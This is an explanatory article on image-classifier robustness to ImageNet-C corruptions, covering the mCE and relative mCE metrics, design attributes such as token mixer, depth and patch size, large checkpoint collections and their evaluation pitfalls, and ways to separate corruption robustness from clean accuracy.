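# Which Design Attributes of Image Classifiers Predict Corruption Error: Evidence from Large Collections of Pretrained Models

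## What corruption error is and what an image classifier is made of

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Researchers usually compare them on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, which has about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 validation images for testing. A classifier's clean error is the percentage of validation images for which its top-scoring label is wrong, and its clean accuracy is 100% minus that error.

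Real cameras also produce grainy, blurred and fogged pictures, and classifiers make more mistakes on them than on clear ones. The increase varies a good deal between classifiers, and several research groups have tried to find out whether a network's design predicts it. They download hundreds of published checkpoints (sets of trained weights, ready to run), test each on artificially degraded photographs, and look for design attributes that correlate with lower error. A design attribute is any recorded property of the architecture, such as the number of layers or the size of the pixel patch that the first layer takes in.

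### ImageNet-C

The usual source of degraded photographs is ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) created it by applying 15 corruption algorithms to the ImageNet validation images.

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
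| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of these imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly toward an object. Brightness is grouped with weather because daylight varies. Each type comes at five severities, from barely noticeable to severe, which makes 75 corruptions and 3.75 million test images. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also added random variation within a severity, so that the fog pattern, for example, differs from image to image. They saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a "Gaussian noise" image also has slight JPEG damage.

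ImageNet-C is only for testing. It measures how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen before, so developers should keep the 15 test corruptions out of training, or at least disclose their use. They may train on ImageNet and any other data, with the usual cropping and mirroring. The benchmark supplies four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and mud-like spatter. The rule against training on the test corruptions still allows training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and some of these closely resemble the test corruptions.

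The benchmark measures a classifier's average performance on images corrupted in ways that are not tailored to that classifier. Adversarial robustness is a separate subject that concerns the worst small change an attacker could find.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Some corruptions are simply harder than others, so a plain average of errors would mix easy and hard tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, the convolutional network whose 2012 ImageNet result began the deep-learning era in computer vision. Write $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the error of classifier $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

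$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{E_{1,c}^{f}+E_{2,c}^{f}+\dots+E_{5,c}^{f}}{E_{1,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}+E_{2,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}+\dots+E_{5,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. AlexNet has no special merit here; any baseline would do. Its average error runs from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise.

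A classifier can reach a low mCE just by being good at clean photographs. Relative mCE tries to take that out by counting only the decline from clean to corrupted images:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruption types. The original paper prints the relative CE formula without the inner brackets, so a reader could think the clean error is subtracted only once, from the total. It is subtracted at every severity, which is the only reading that gives ResNet-50's published relative CE of 104 on Gaussian noise. Subtracting it once would give about 83.

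The two scores can disagree. The following example uses AlexNet's real errors and two invented models, on a benchmark cut down to two corruption types, Gaussian noise and brightness. Model A has a clean error of 38%, and its errors at the five severities of Gaussian noise are 50, 60, 75, 90 and 95%. These add up to 370, against 443 for AlexNet, so its CE is 370/443, or 83.5%. The relative version subtracts five times the clean error from each total, using 38 for Model A and 43.5 for AlexNet, which gives 180/225.5, or 79.8%. Model B is much better on clean images, with an error of 20%.

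| | AlexNet | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error (%) | 43.5 | 38.0 | 20.0 |
| Mean error, Gaussian noise (%) | 88.6 | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| Mean error, brightness (%) | 56.5 | 45.0 | 31.0 |
| CE, Gaussian noise | 100 | 83.5 | 76.7 |
| CE, brightness | 100 | 79.6 | 54.9 |
| **mCE** | 100 | **81.6** | **65.8** |
| Relative CE, Gaussian noise | 100 | 79.8 | 106.4 |
| Relative CE, brightness | 100 | 53.8 | 84.6 |
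| **Relative mCE** | 100 | **66.8** | **95.5** |

Model B has a much lower mCE, but Model A has a lower relative mCE, even though it makes more mistakes than Model B on both corruptions. Model B is the better choice for anyone who only wants correct labels on bad photographs. Relative mCE measures only how much accuracy a classifier loses when images are corrupted, so it can make a classifier with low accuracy on clean images look good. For example, a classifier that always returned the same label would be wrong on 99.9% of images, clean or corrupted, and would get a perfect relative mCE of zero.

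Relative mCE is also more sensitive to errors on corruptions that affect AlexNet less. AlexNet loses 48.8 points of accuracy on impulse noise and 13.0 on brightness, so an extra point of error on brightness changes the relative CE almost four times as much. SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, has a CE of 134 on JPEG compression and a relative CE of 229.

Later studies often report measures other than mCE. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports 1 − mCE, so that higher is better. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) divides corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy. Others report effective robustness, which is a model's distance from a line fitted through many models. Comparing mCE itself across papers also takes some care, because research groups have run slightly different ImageNet-C pipelines, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness*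 (2020) points out.

### Three kinds of network

An image classifier turns a picture into a grid of positions, called a feature map, in which each position holds a list of numbers, called channels. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers of modern vision networks as doing two jobs, combining the numbers at one position and passing information between positions. The main kinds of network differ mostly in how they pass information between positions.

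Convolutional networks slide a small window of weights, the kernel, across the feature map. Each output depends on a neighbourhood, often 3×3 positions, and the same weights apply everywhere. The standard example is ResNet, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). A shortcut adds each block's input to its output, so the block has to learn only a correction. These shortcuts made very deep networks usable. Without them, a 34-layer network had a higher ImageNet error than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%); with them, the 34-layer network's error was almost three points lower than the 18-layer network's.

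The vision transformer (ViT), described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It then applies self-attention, in which each token's new value is an average over all tokens, weighted according to their contents. This lets information cross the whole picture in one layer. ViTs have few built-in assumptions about images, so they need more training data to compensate. In that paper, ViTs trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. Pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images closed or reversed the gap.

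MLP-Mixers start from the same patches but use neither convolution nor attention. They arrange the patches in a table with one row per patch and one column per channel, then alternate two small fully connected networks (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs). One is applied to each column and mixes positions, and the other is applied to each row and mixes channels. After training, the weights that mix positions are the same for every image, whereas attention computes new ones for each image.

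### The design attributes

**Token mixer.** This is the operation that passes information between positions. The term comes from Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, who noticed that transformers and Mixers share a skeleton and differ in one slot. With $X$ as the table of tokens, a block computes

$$Y = X + \mathrm{TokenMixer}(\mathrm{Norm}(X)), \qquad Z = Y + \sigma(\mathrm{Norm}(Y)W_1)W_2$$

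where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights. To see how much the slot matters, Yu and colleagues filled it with a plain average over neighbouring positions, which has nothing to learn. The resulting PoolFormer reached 82.1% on ImageNet, slightly above a well-tuned ViT with about half as many parameters again. That result concerns clean accuracy, and it does not settle what the token mixer does for corrupted images. Nor does every network have a single token mixer: CAFormer, which *DualFormer* (2026) takes as a representative design, uses convolution in its early stages and self-attention in its later ones.

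**Depth and width.** Depth is the number of layers or blocks in sequence, and width is the number of channels. Model families usually increase both at once. ViT-Base has 12 layers and a width of 768, while ViT-Large has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of depth from that of width. ConvNeXt is an exception. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, made it by changing a ResNet step by step toward a transformer's design while keeping convolution. ConvNeXt-Small has the same width as ConvNeXt-Tiny but 27 blocks in its third stage instead of 9. Every stage of ConvNeXt-Base is a third wider than in Small, at the same depth.

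**Hierarchical or isotropic layout.** Hierarchical networks shrink the feature map in stages and usually add channels. In ResNet-50, the four stages work on grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7. Isotropic networks, such as the original ViT and the Mixer, keep one resolution throughout. Convolutional networks tend to be hierarchical and attention networks isotropic, but either operation can be used in either layout. Liu and colleagues built isotropic ConvNeXts that roughly matched ViTs of the same size on clean accuracy, and the Swin Transformer is a hierarchical network with attention. For hierarchical networks, one can also record the stage layout, which is the number of blocks in each stage. ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, and ConvNeXt-Tiny has 3, 3, 9 and 3.

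**Stem and patch size.** The stem is the first layer or layers, which turn pixels into features. ResNet's stem is a 7×7 convolution that moves two pixels at a time, followed by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. A ViT's stem cuts the image into patches with a convolution whose kernel is the size of a patch and whose windows don't overlap. A patch size of 16 therefore means a 16×16 stem kernel, and *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano et al., 2025) treats stem kernel size and patch size as one attribute. Names such as ViT-L/16 give the model size and then the patch size. Patch size and input resolution together set the number of tokens. A 224×224 image yields 196 tokens with patches of 16 and 49 with patches of 32.

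**Normalization** layers rescale a network's internal values to keep training stable. Batch normalization, the usual choice in older convolutional networks, rescales each channel by its mean and variance over a batch of training images, and at test time uses averages stored during training. Layer normalization computes the mean and variance within one image, so it needs no stored averages. Most transformers compute them over the channels of a single token, but PoolFormer's "modified" layer normalization computes them over all tokens as well as channels, so methods with similar names can differ.

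These attributes tend to occur together. A typical ResNet combines convolution, batch normalization, a hierarchical layout and a small overlapping stem, and a typical ViT differs from it on all four. A gap in corruption error between the two families could therefore come from any of these attributes or from differences in training.

### The 2019 result

When they introduced ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich tested seven convolutional networks from the preceding years.

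| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error nearly halved and mCE fell by 23 points, but relative mCE got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that accuracy gains explained most of the drop in mCE and that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed".

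Whether more accurate models are more robust depends on how robustness is scored. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) counted errors only on images that a model had classified correctly before the change, and found that more accurate models were more robust to shifts in position and to the natural changes between video frames. For synthetic distortions, more accurate models were also more robust to colour changes, but accuracy did not correlate with robustness to noisy distortions.

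It also depends on which networks one tests, and the same 2019 paper has the best evidence for that. DenseNet-121, in which layers reuse the outputs of many earlier layers, had a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower relative mCE (92.8). ResNeXt-50, which splits its convolutions into parallel groups, reached 88.6, and the larger ResNeXt-101 reached 80.1. In the table above, adding batch normalization to VGG-19 lowered relative mCE by nearly 12 points. So some design choices seemed to matter, and Hendrycks and Dietterich guessed that more depth, width and feature reuse would help further. But a dozen or so networks were too few to show which of these lowered relative mCE.

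Newer networks have lower corruption error, but they differ from older ones in so many ways that it is hard to tell which change is responsible. In 2022 Liu and colleagues reported an mCE of 38.8 for their largest ConvNeXt, about half of ResNet-50's. But that model was also far bigger than ResNet-50, took larger images, had a newer training recipe, and had seen about 14 million images in pretraining. The recipe alone raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Comparisons at equal clean accuracy have the same weakness. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) compared a ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-50 that had almost the same clean accuracy, about 81%. The ViT classified 58.9% of ImageNet-C images correctly, and the ResNet-50 classified 52.0%. But the ResNet-50 had gone through a special training procedure with extra web images, so the seven-point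 gap is hard to attribute to architecture.

One approach is to test many more models. Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), mainly to learn whether robustness to synthetic damage carries over to natural changes in the data. Hesse and colleagues later tested 326 models, and Kim and colleagues tested 1,174. Kim and colleagues criticize most earlier comparisons for treating an architecture as a single unit or letting training recipes vary. A collection of that size contains closer comparisons, such as two ViT-Base checkpoints that share a training recipe, training data and input resolution but differ in patch size (16 versus 32 pixels).

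## How the model collections are assembled and tested

Researchers choose checkpoints, record their design attributes, run them all on the same corrupted images and score the predictions. They mostly use other people's checkpoints because training is slow. Hesse and colleagues estimate that retraining their 326 models on a second dataset, at ten hours each, would take about 136 days. Testing is much faster, although running all 326 models on the 3.75 million ImageNet-C images still requires 1.2 billion predictions.

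### The main studies

Most of the groups that built these collections were not mainly studying architecture. Taori and colleagues, for example, studied natural changes in the data. Their 204 models include 78 standard ones, 86 with some measure meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than usual. Vision transformers appeared a few months later, so the collection has none.

Djolonga and colleagues tested 39 models in 2021. In 2023, the ARES benchmark, from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, covered 55 models, and a survey of corruption robustness by Wang and colleagues covered 35. Feuer and colleagues analysed over 650 models that year, but they studied robustness to natural changes in the data.

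The largest collection comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested every pretrained model they found in timm (PyTorch Image Models), a free software library that provides many architectures and their trained weights through a common interface.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 checkpoints that differ only in training. They kept the architecture fixed and did not allow even a change of activation function. Accuracy on ImageNet-C still ranged from 28.8% to 59.5%. Because every model shares one architecture, the collection cannot show how architecture affects accuracy.

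| Study | Year | Models | Source | Corruption test | Method of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | 2020 | 204 | Pretrained ImageNet models, AlexNet to EfficientNet | 38 corruptions, including those of ImageNet-C | Distance from a line fitted through standard models |
| Djolonga and colleagues | 2021 | 39 | Convolutional networks | ImageNet-C, plus natural changes | Effect of data size, model size and preprocessing |
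| ARES benchmark | 2023 | 55 | Convolutional networks and transformers | ImageNet-C | 1 − mCE |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 35 | Widely used networks | ImageNet-C | Scores set against model and data size |
| Feuer and colleagues | 2023 | Over 650 | Published classifiers | Natural changes | Large collection set against controlled training runs |
| Gavrikov and Keuper | 2024 | 48 | ResNet-50 checkpoints trained on ImageNet only | 19 corruptions (ImageNet-C with its four extras) | One architecture, different training |
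| Hesse and colleagues | 2025 | 326 | Public models, a few with further training | ImageNet-C | Corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, on matched subsets |
| Kim and colleagues | 2025 | 1,174 | timm | Gaussian noise only | Change in rank, on matched pairs |

The number of models in a study is a poor measure of how much we can learn from it about design. Kim and colleagues test the most models, but on only one corruption. Hesse and colleagues use all of ImageNet-C, but they group their models by broad family and training type.

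### Reading attributes from names

Many attributes come from a checkpoint's name. Kim and colleagues give the example `vit_base_patch16_224.augreg_in1k`, a vision transformer of "base" size with 16-pixel patches and an input of 224×224 pixels. The part after the dot gives the training recipe, here AugReg, and the training data, here ImageNet-1k (the usual 1,000 classes). A recipe is the combination of image augmentation, loss function, optimizer, schedule and training length that produced the weights. An ending such as `in21k_ft_in1k` means the developers pretrained the network on the larger ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1k.

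This makes it easy to find matched pairs, which differ in one recorded attribute and agree on the rest, for example by replacing `patch16` with `patch32` in a model's name. Matched models may still differ in attributes that aren't recorded. The name leaves out the number of layers, the type of normalization and the activation function, so a researcher who wants those has to look them up in the code or the original paper.

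Labels can also be wrong. In their full results table, Hesse and colleagues list three InceptionNeXt networks as transformers, although InceptionNeXt uses convolutions to mix information across positions. The table also lists a ConvNeXt-B with 28 million parameters and a ConvNeXt-T with 88 million, both in a modified version called B-cos. These sizes are swapped, since the ordinary ConvNeXt-T has 29 million parameters and the ordinary ConvNeXt-B has 89 million. A few such errors have little effect in a collection of 326 models but can affect a comparison of a dozen.

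### Why a collection is a convenience sample

These models are a convenience sample, chosen from those that were published and easy to download rather than drawn at random from all the image classifiers one could build. Hesse and colleagues report that they took models that were public and free for academic use, aimed for the most popular and most accurate, and added some with unusual designs.

Some families and recipes therefore make up a large share of the models. In Kim and colleagues' main table of vision transformers, 19 of the 29 checkpoints come from the AugReg recipe. A pattern across those 19 might reflect a general effect of patch size or resolution, or it might hold only for networks trained with that recipe. Kim and colleagues find effects in the same direction in several other recipes, which is some evidence that the pattern is general, but most of those recipes contribute only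 a single pair of checkpoints.

Checkpoints from one research group also resemble each other more than checkpoints from different groups do, so a collection contains less information than its size suggests. Survey statistics has a rule of thumb for this. If $n$ checkpoints come in groups of $m$, and scores within a group have correlation $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

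independent checkpoints. With a hundred checkpoints in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 18. Real collections have groups of very different sizes, so this is only a rough guide, but a p-value that treats 1,174 checkpoints as 1,174 independent experiments will be far too small.

A more serious problem is that particular training recipes come with particular architectures. The collection of Hesse and colleagues includes 57 checkpoints trained with three related recipes called A1, A2 and A3. All 57 are convolutional networks, and they make up more than a sixth of the collection. In a simple average over the collection, any effect of these recipes on corruption error will therefore look like an effect of convolution. Adding more checkpoints of the same kind would not separate the two effects. That would take a transformer trained with A1, or a comparison that leaves the recipe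 out.

Selection for accuracy can also bias comparisons between designs, because developers publish designs that did well on clean ImageNet. If an unusual design enters the library only when someone has found a very good training recipe for it, the published models will make the design look better than it typically is.

### The design of Hesse and colleagues

Hesse and colleagues measured nine properties of each model, including clean accuracy, corruption robustness, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and number of parameters. They used most checkpoints unchanged. Some networks had been trained on images without labels and could not yet assign ImageNet classes, so the researchers either trained a new final layer or fine-tuned the whole network.

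Their corruption score is relative corrupted accuracy,

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{A_{\mathrm{corr}}}{A}$$

where $A$ is accuracy on the clean validation images and $A_{\mathrm{corr}}$ is the average accuracy over the corruption types and severities of ImageNet-C. The original ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 0.76 and a CR of 0.51, so it classifies about 39% of the corrupted images correctly. Unlike mCE, this score does not use AlexNet's errors to balance easy and hard corruptions.

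They then made ten comparisons, seven about training and three about model design. Each comparison uses only the networks available in every version it needs, so the set of networks varies. For adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to make it misclassify them, they found 11 networks with both an ordinary and an adversarially trained checkpoint. For the effect of pretraining on ImageNet-21k, they had 14 convolutional networks and 16 transformers.

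Comparing matched models is much better than comparing the average of all adversarially trained models with the average of everything else, but some of the matches are loose. In the comparison of training data, for example, ResNet-50 is paired with BiT-M ResNet-50, which also replaces batch normalization with group normalization (each image is normalized separately, in groups of channels). The two models therefore differ in a design attribute as well as in training data.

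Convolutional networks have no natural counterparts among transformers, so Hesse and colleagues used different rules to compare the two families. They excluded convolutional networks from before 2020, took equal numbers from each family for each kind of training, and compared models only when their parameter counts differed by at most one million. This gave 46 entries per family, with both families averaging 0.81 clean accuracy. Hesse and colleagues say they had less control here than in their other comparisons and advise caution. The other two design comparisons cover B-cos layers, which push a network's weights to align with its input, and vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with text. None of the ten comparisons isolates the effect of depth, width, patch size or normalization.

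For each difference in averages, they ran a t-test, which gives the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. In their table, three asterisks mean p < 0.05, two mean p < 0.1 and one means p < 0.2, which are looser thresholds than most readers will expect. Leaving out parameter counts, the table has 96 comparisons with a baseline. If no real differences existed, about five would still get three asterisks, and about 19 would get at least one.

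Some models also appear more than once in a comparison, because several variants share the same counterpart. The repeats keep the averages fair but add no new information, so a t-test that counts each one as a separate observation will give p-values that are too small. The individual scores are more useful for checking a claim. The group has published them all, with an interactive plot that readers can filter by architecture, training data and type of training.

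### Evaluation choices that move the scores

Two groups can get different results from the same checkpoint on the same benchmark if they prepare the images differently. Researchers usually resize clean ImageNet photographs to 256 pixels on the shorter side, then crop out the central 224×224 square. ImageNet-C images are already resized and cropped, so Gavrikov and Keuper use them unchanged. They point out that some earlier studies resized and cropped these images again.

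The second pass enlarges a 224-pixel image to 256 and crops it back to 224, which keeps only the central 77% of the picture and cuts off parts of objects near the edge. The enlargement also blends neighbouring pixels. If each pixel has independent noise, standard bilinear resizing leaves on average about 44% of the noise variance, which makes the noise test easier. Blur tests don't become easier in this way because blurred images have no such noise to remove. The size of the resulting measurement error therefore depends on the corruption, and probably on the network too.

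Some checkpoints take images of 384×384 pixels, so a researcher has to enlarge ImageNet-C images by a factor of 1.7 to test them, which adds no detail and smooths the noise. Running the checkpoint at 224 pixels avoids the enlargement but uses a size the network wasn't trained for. Gavrikov and Keuper could use 224 pixels throughout because they tested only ResNet-50s. Another option is to apply the corruptions to the original photographs, as Kim and colleagues did with Gaussian noise. These are three different tests, so researchers studying input resolution need to report which one they used.

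Recompression can weaken pixel noise because JPEG discards fine detail, and pixel noise is mostly fine detail. The published ImageNet-C files were compressed again after corruption. Noise that a researcher adds in memory is not compressed afterward, so it can be harsher at the same nominal strength. The software that decodes the JPEG files can also change the results. For this reason, Gavrikov and Keuper ran every model on one system, and they warn against copying scores from different papers into one table.

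Each checkpoint also requires pixel values on a particular scale, usually obtained by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. A collection of several hundred models has several such conventions, and a mistake in applying one may affect only part of the collection. When a group of scores is surprising, it is therefore worth checking whether they all came from the same source.

### The A1, A2 and A3 puzzle

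In the study by Hesse and colleagues, the three recipes mentioned above had the largest effect on corruption scores. A1 trains for 600 epochs (passes through the training set), A2 for 300 and A3 for 100. All three use modern augmentation and optimizers. Across 19 convolutional architectures, average relative corrupted accuracy was 0.50 with standard training and 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04 with A1, A2 and A3, while clean accuracy barely changed.

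Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipes encourage "overfitting" to the training distribution, so that the networks do well on ordinary photographs but generalize badly to other images. That would be remarkable, since even AlexNet scores 0.34 on the same measure. It would mean that a popular set of training recipes makes a network unable to handle any slightly damaged picture.

An independent test produced very different results. The supplement to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* lists ImageNet-C accuracy for ResNet-50s trained with each of the three recipes and for one trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. The clean accuracies in the two studies agree to the nearest percentage point, so both studies very likely tested the same checkpoints.

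| ResNet-50 checkpoint | Clean accuracy (%), Gavrikov and Keuper | ImageNet-C accuracy (%), Gavrikov and Keuper | Ratio of the two | Relative corrupted accuracy, Hesse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.15 | 41.12 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| A1 | 80.10 | 50.93 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 79.80 | 48.98 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| A3 | 77.55 | 41.03 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| DINO | 75.28 | 39.61 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

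The two studies roughly agree on the original ResNet-50 but differ by a factor of ten or more on the other four networks. Gavrikov and Keuper average over 19 corruptions instead of 15, but this cannot explain the gap. Even if the A1 network did as well on the four extra corruptions as on clean images, its average on the other 15 would still be about 43%, for a ratio of 0.54. A second round of resizing and cropping can't plausibly explain a drop from about 50% to 4% either.

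The overfitting explanation also predicts the wrong order. If long training were the problem, A3 should suffer least because it has the fewest epochs. In Hesse and colleagues' results, however, it has the lowest average of the three. In Gavrikov and Keuper's results, the longer recipes do better on corrupted images, both in plain accuracy and relative to clean accuracy.

The same collapse in scores occurs in checkpoints unrelated to these recipes. Hesse and colleagues give the standard RegNet-Y-4GF, a mid-sized member of a family of convolutional networks, a score of 0.02, while the next smaller and next larger members score 0.55 and 0.57. CLIP, a vision-language model, scores 0.45 with a ResNet-50 as its image network and 0.04 with a ResNet-101. These differences are hard to explain by any property of the networks.

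A fault in the evaluation is therefore much more likely than overfitting, but the published tables do not show what such a fault might be. Batch normalization could be involved, since all of the collapsed networks named here use it, but so do many networks that scored normally.

Three of the 19 standard models also have collapsed scores, and without them the standard average would be about 0.59 instead of 0.50. RegNet-Y-4GF is also among the 46 convolutional entries in the comparison with transformers. Giving it a score like its neighbours' would raise the convolutional average by about 0.01 for each of its entries. The gap between the two groups is 0.07, so that result does not depend on this model's score.

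The finding on semi-supervised training, which combines labelled and unlabelled images, is more doubtful. Hesse and colleagues conclude that this training harms corruption robustness, because the average falls from 0.58 to 0.45 across 13 networks. Eight of the 13 are EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks, and their average rises from 0.61 to 0.69. The other five are ResNets and ResNeXts whose semi-supervised versions score between 0.05 and 0.08, the same range as the collapsed checkpoints above.

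Correlations over the whole collection are suspect for the same reason. Hesse and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.01 between adversarial robustness and corruption robustness across the 326 models, but 0.65 on a smaller set chosen to resemble the models in the ARES benchmark. They attribute the difference to the narrower choice of models in that earlier work. But the full collection also includes the 57 A1, A2 and A3 checkpoints, which mostly combine high adversarial scores with corruption scores near zero, and those alone would pull the correlation down.

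## Separating corruption robustness from clean accuracy

Classifiers that do well on clean photographs usually do well on corrupted ones too. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-C across 39 networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that both tests ranked the networks in the same order. Almost any design attribute that raises clean accuracy will therefore be associated with higher corrupted accuracy. To find out whether an attribute helps with corrupted images in particular, researchers have to control for clean accuracy.

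Researchers commonly use four measures to separate corruption robustness from clean accuracy: the absolute drop, relative corrupted accuracy, rank difference and effective robustness. Each compares a checkpoint's corrupted accuracy with the value expected from its clean accuracy, but they define that expected value differently and can rank the same two checkpoints in opposite orders.

### Absolute drop and relative corrupted accuracy

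With $A$ as accuracy on clean images and $A_{\mathrm{corr}}$ as accuracy on corrupted ones, the absolute drop is

$$D=A-A_{\mathrm{corr}}$$

The drop, $D$, from which relative mCE is built, stays the same when clean and corrupted accuracy rise by the same number of points. Hesse and colleagues use relative corrupted accuracy, the ratio $A_{\mathrm{corr}}/A$, which stays the same when the two rise in proportion, so a network with 10% more correct answers on clean images needs 10% more on corrupted ones to keep the same score.

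Results from Taori and colleagues show that comparisons of robustness can depend on whether it is measured by the drop in accuracy or by the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. Averaged over their corruptions, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 21.6% and ResNet-50's falls from 76.1% to 41.6%. Both models lose about 35 points, so they are about equally robust by the drop, but ResNet-50 is far more robust by the ratio, at 0.55 compared with 0.38 for AlexNet.

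Both measures are also hard to interpret when accuracy is very low or very high. As with relative mCE, a network with low clean accuracy can have a small drop because it has little accuracy to lose. On a mild corruption, networks that classify nearly every image correctly all have drops near zero and ratios near 1, so any effect of design is hard to see.

### Rank difference

Kim and colleagues rank all 1,174 of their checkpoints by accuracy, once on clean images and once on noisy ones, and subtract:

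$$\mathrm{RankDiff}_i=\mathrm{rank}_{\mathrm{noisy}}(i)-\mathrm{rank}_{\mathrm{clean}}(i)$$

Rank 1 is the most accurate checkpoint, so a negative value means that a checkpoint moved up under noise.

Their justification assumes that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as noise gets stronger. Suppose checkpoint $i$ starts at accuracy $p_i$ and loses $\rho_i$ points per unit of noise. It will overtake a checkpoint $j$ that started higher but falls faster once the noise strength passes

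$$\tau^{*}_{ij}=\frac{p_i-p_j}{\rho_i-\rho_j}$$

The rank difference, apart from its sign, is then the number of checkpoints that $i$ overtakes minus the number that overtake it. This measure is convenient because it needs no fitted line and has no units. But the straight-line assumption is safest for weak noise, and this noise has a standard deviation between 20% and 44% of the full pixel range, strong enough to reduce one small ViT's accuracy from 78.4% to 30.5%.

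A bigger problem is that checkpoints are more crowded at some accuracy levels than at others. Going from 79.15% to 81.10% on clean images moves a checkpoint up 186 places, or about 95 per percentage point. Going from 60.23% to 62.21% on noisy images moves it up only 37, or about 19 per point. Small differences in clean accuracy can therefore greatly change the rank difference.

A checkpoint's clean rank also limits how far it can move. The 50th checkpoint can rise by at most 49 places, while the 1,075th can rise by more than a thousand and fall by only 99. Because the two rankings agree imperfectly, checkpoints near the bottom of the clean ranking will also tend to move up and those near the top will tend to move down, whatever their design. If the rankings have correlation $r$, the rank of a checkpoint with clean rank $R$ should change by roughly $-(1-r)(R-587.5)$, where 587.5 is the middle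 of the 1,174 ranks and a negative change is a rise. Kim and colleagues advise against treating a single rank difference as a robustness score and compare pairs of checkpoints instead. Comparing pairs helps most when the two checkpoints have similar clean ranks.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues estimate the expected accuracy from data. They plot corrupted (or otherwise shifted) accuracy against clean accuracy for many networks, fit a line, and measure how far above or below it a network lies:

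$$\rho=A_{\mathrm{corr}}-\beta(A),\qquad \operatorname{logit}\beta(A)=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}(A),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the intercept and slope of the line. The logit stretches both ends of the accuracy scale, so a rise from 90% to 92% counts about three times as much as a rise from 60% to 62%. A straight line on the ordinary scale can predict impossible values. For example, a line through the AlexNet and ResNet-50 averages above would give a network with 30% clean accuracy a corrupted accuracy below zero.

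On logit axes, a line through the same two networks has a slope of 1.06 and an intercept of −1.57. The line predicts that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network with 69.8% clean accuracy, will classify 33.6% of corrupted images correctly. It gets 38.8% right, so its effective robustness is +5.3 points. VGG-13 has almost the same clean accuracy, 69.9%, but gets only 28.5% right, so its effective robustness is −5.2 points. A line through more networks would give somewhat different values.

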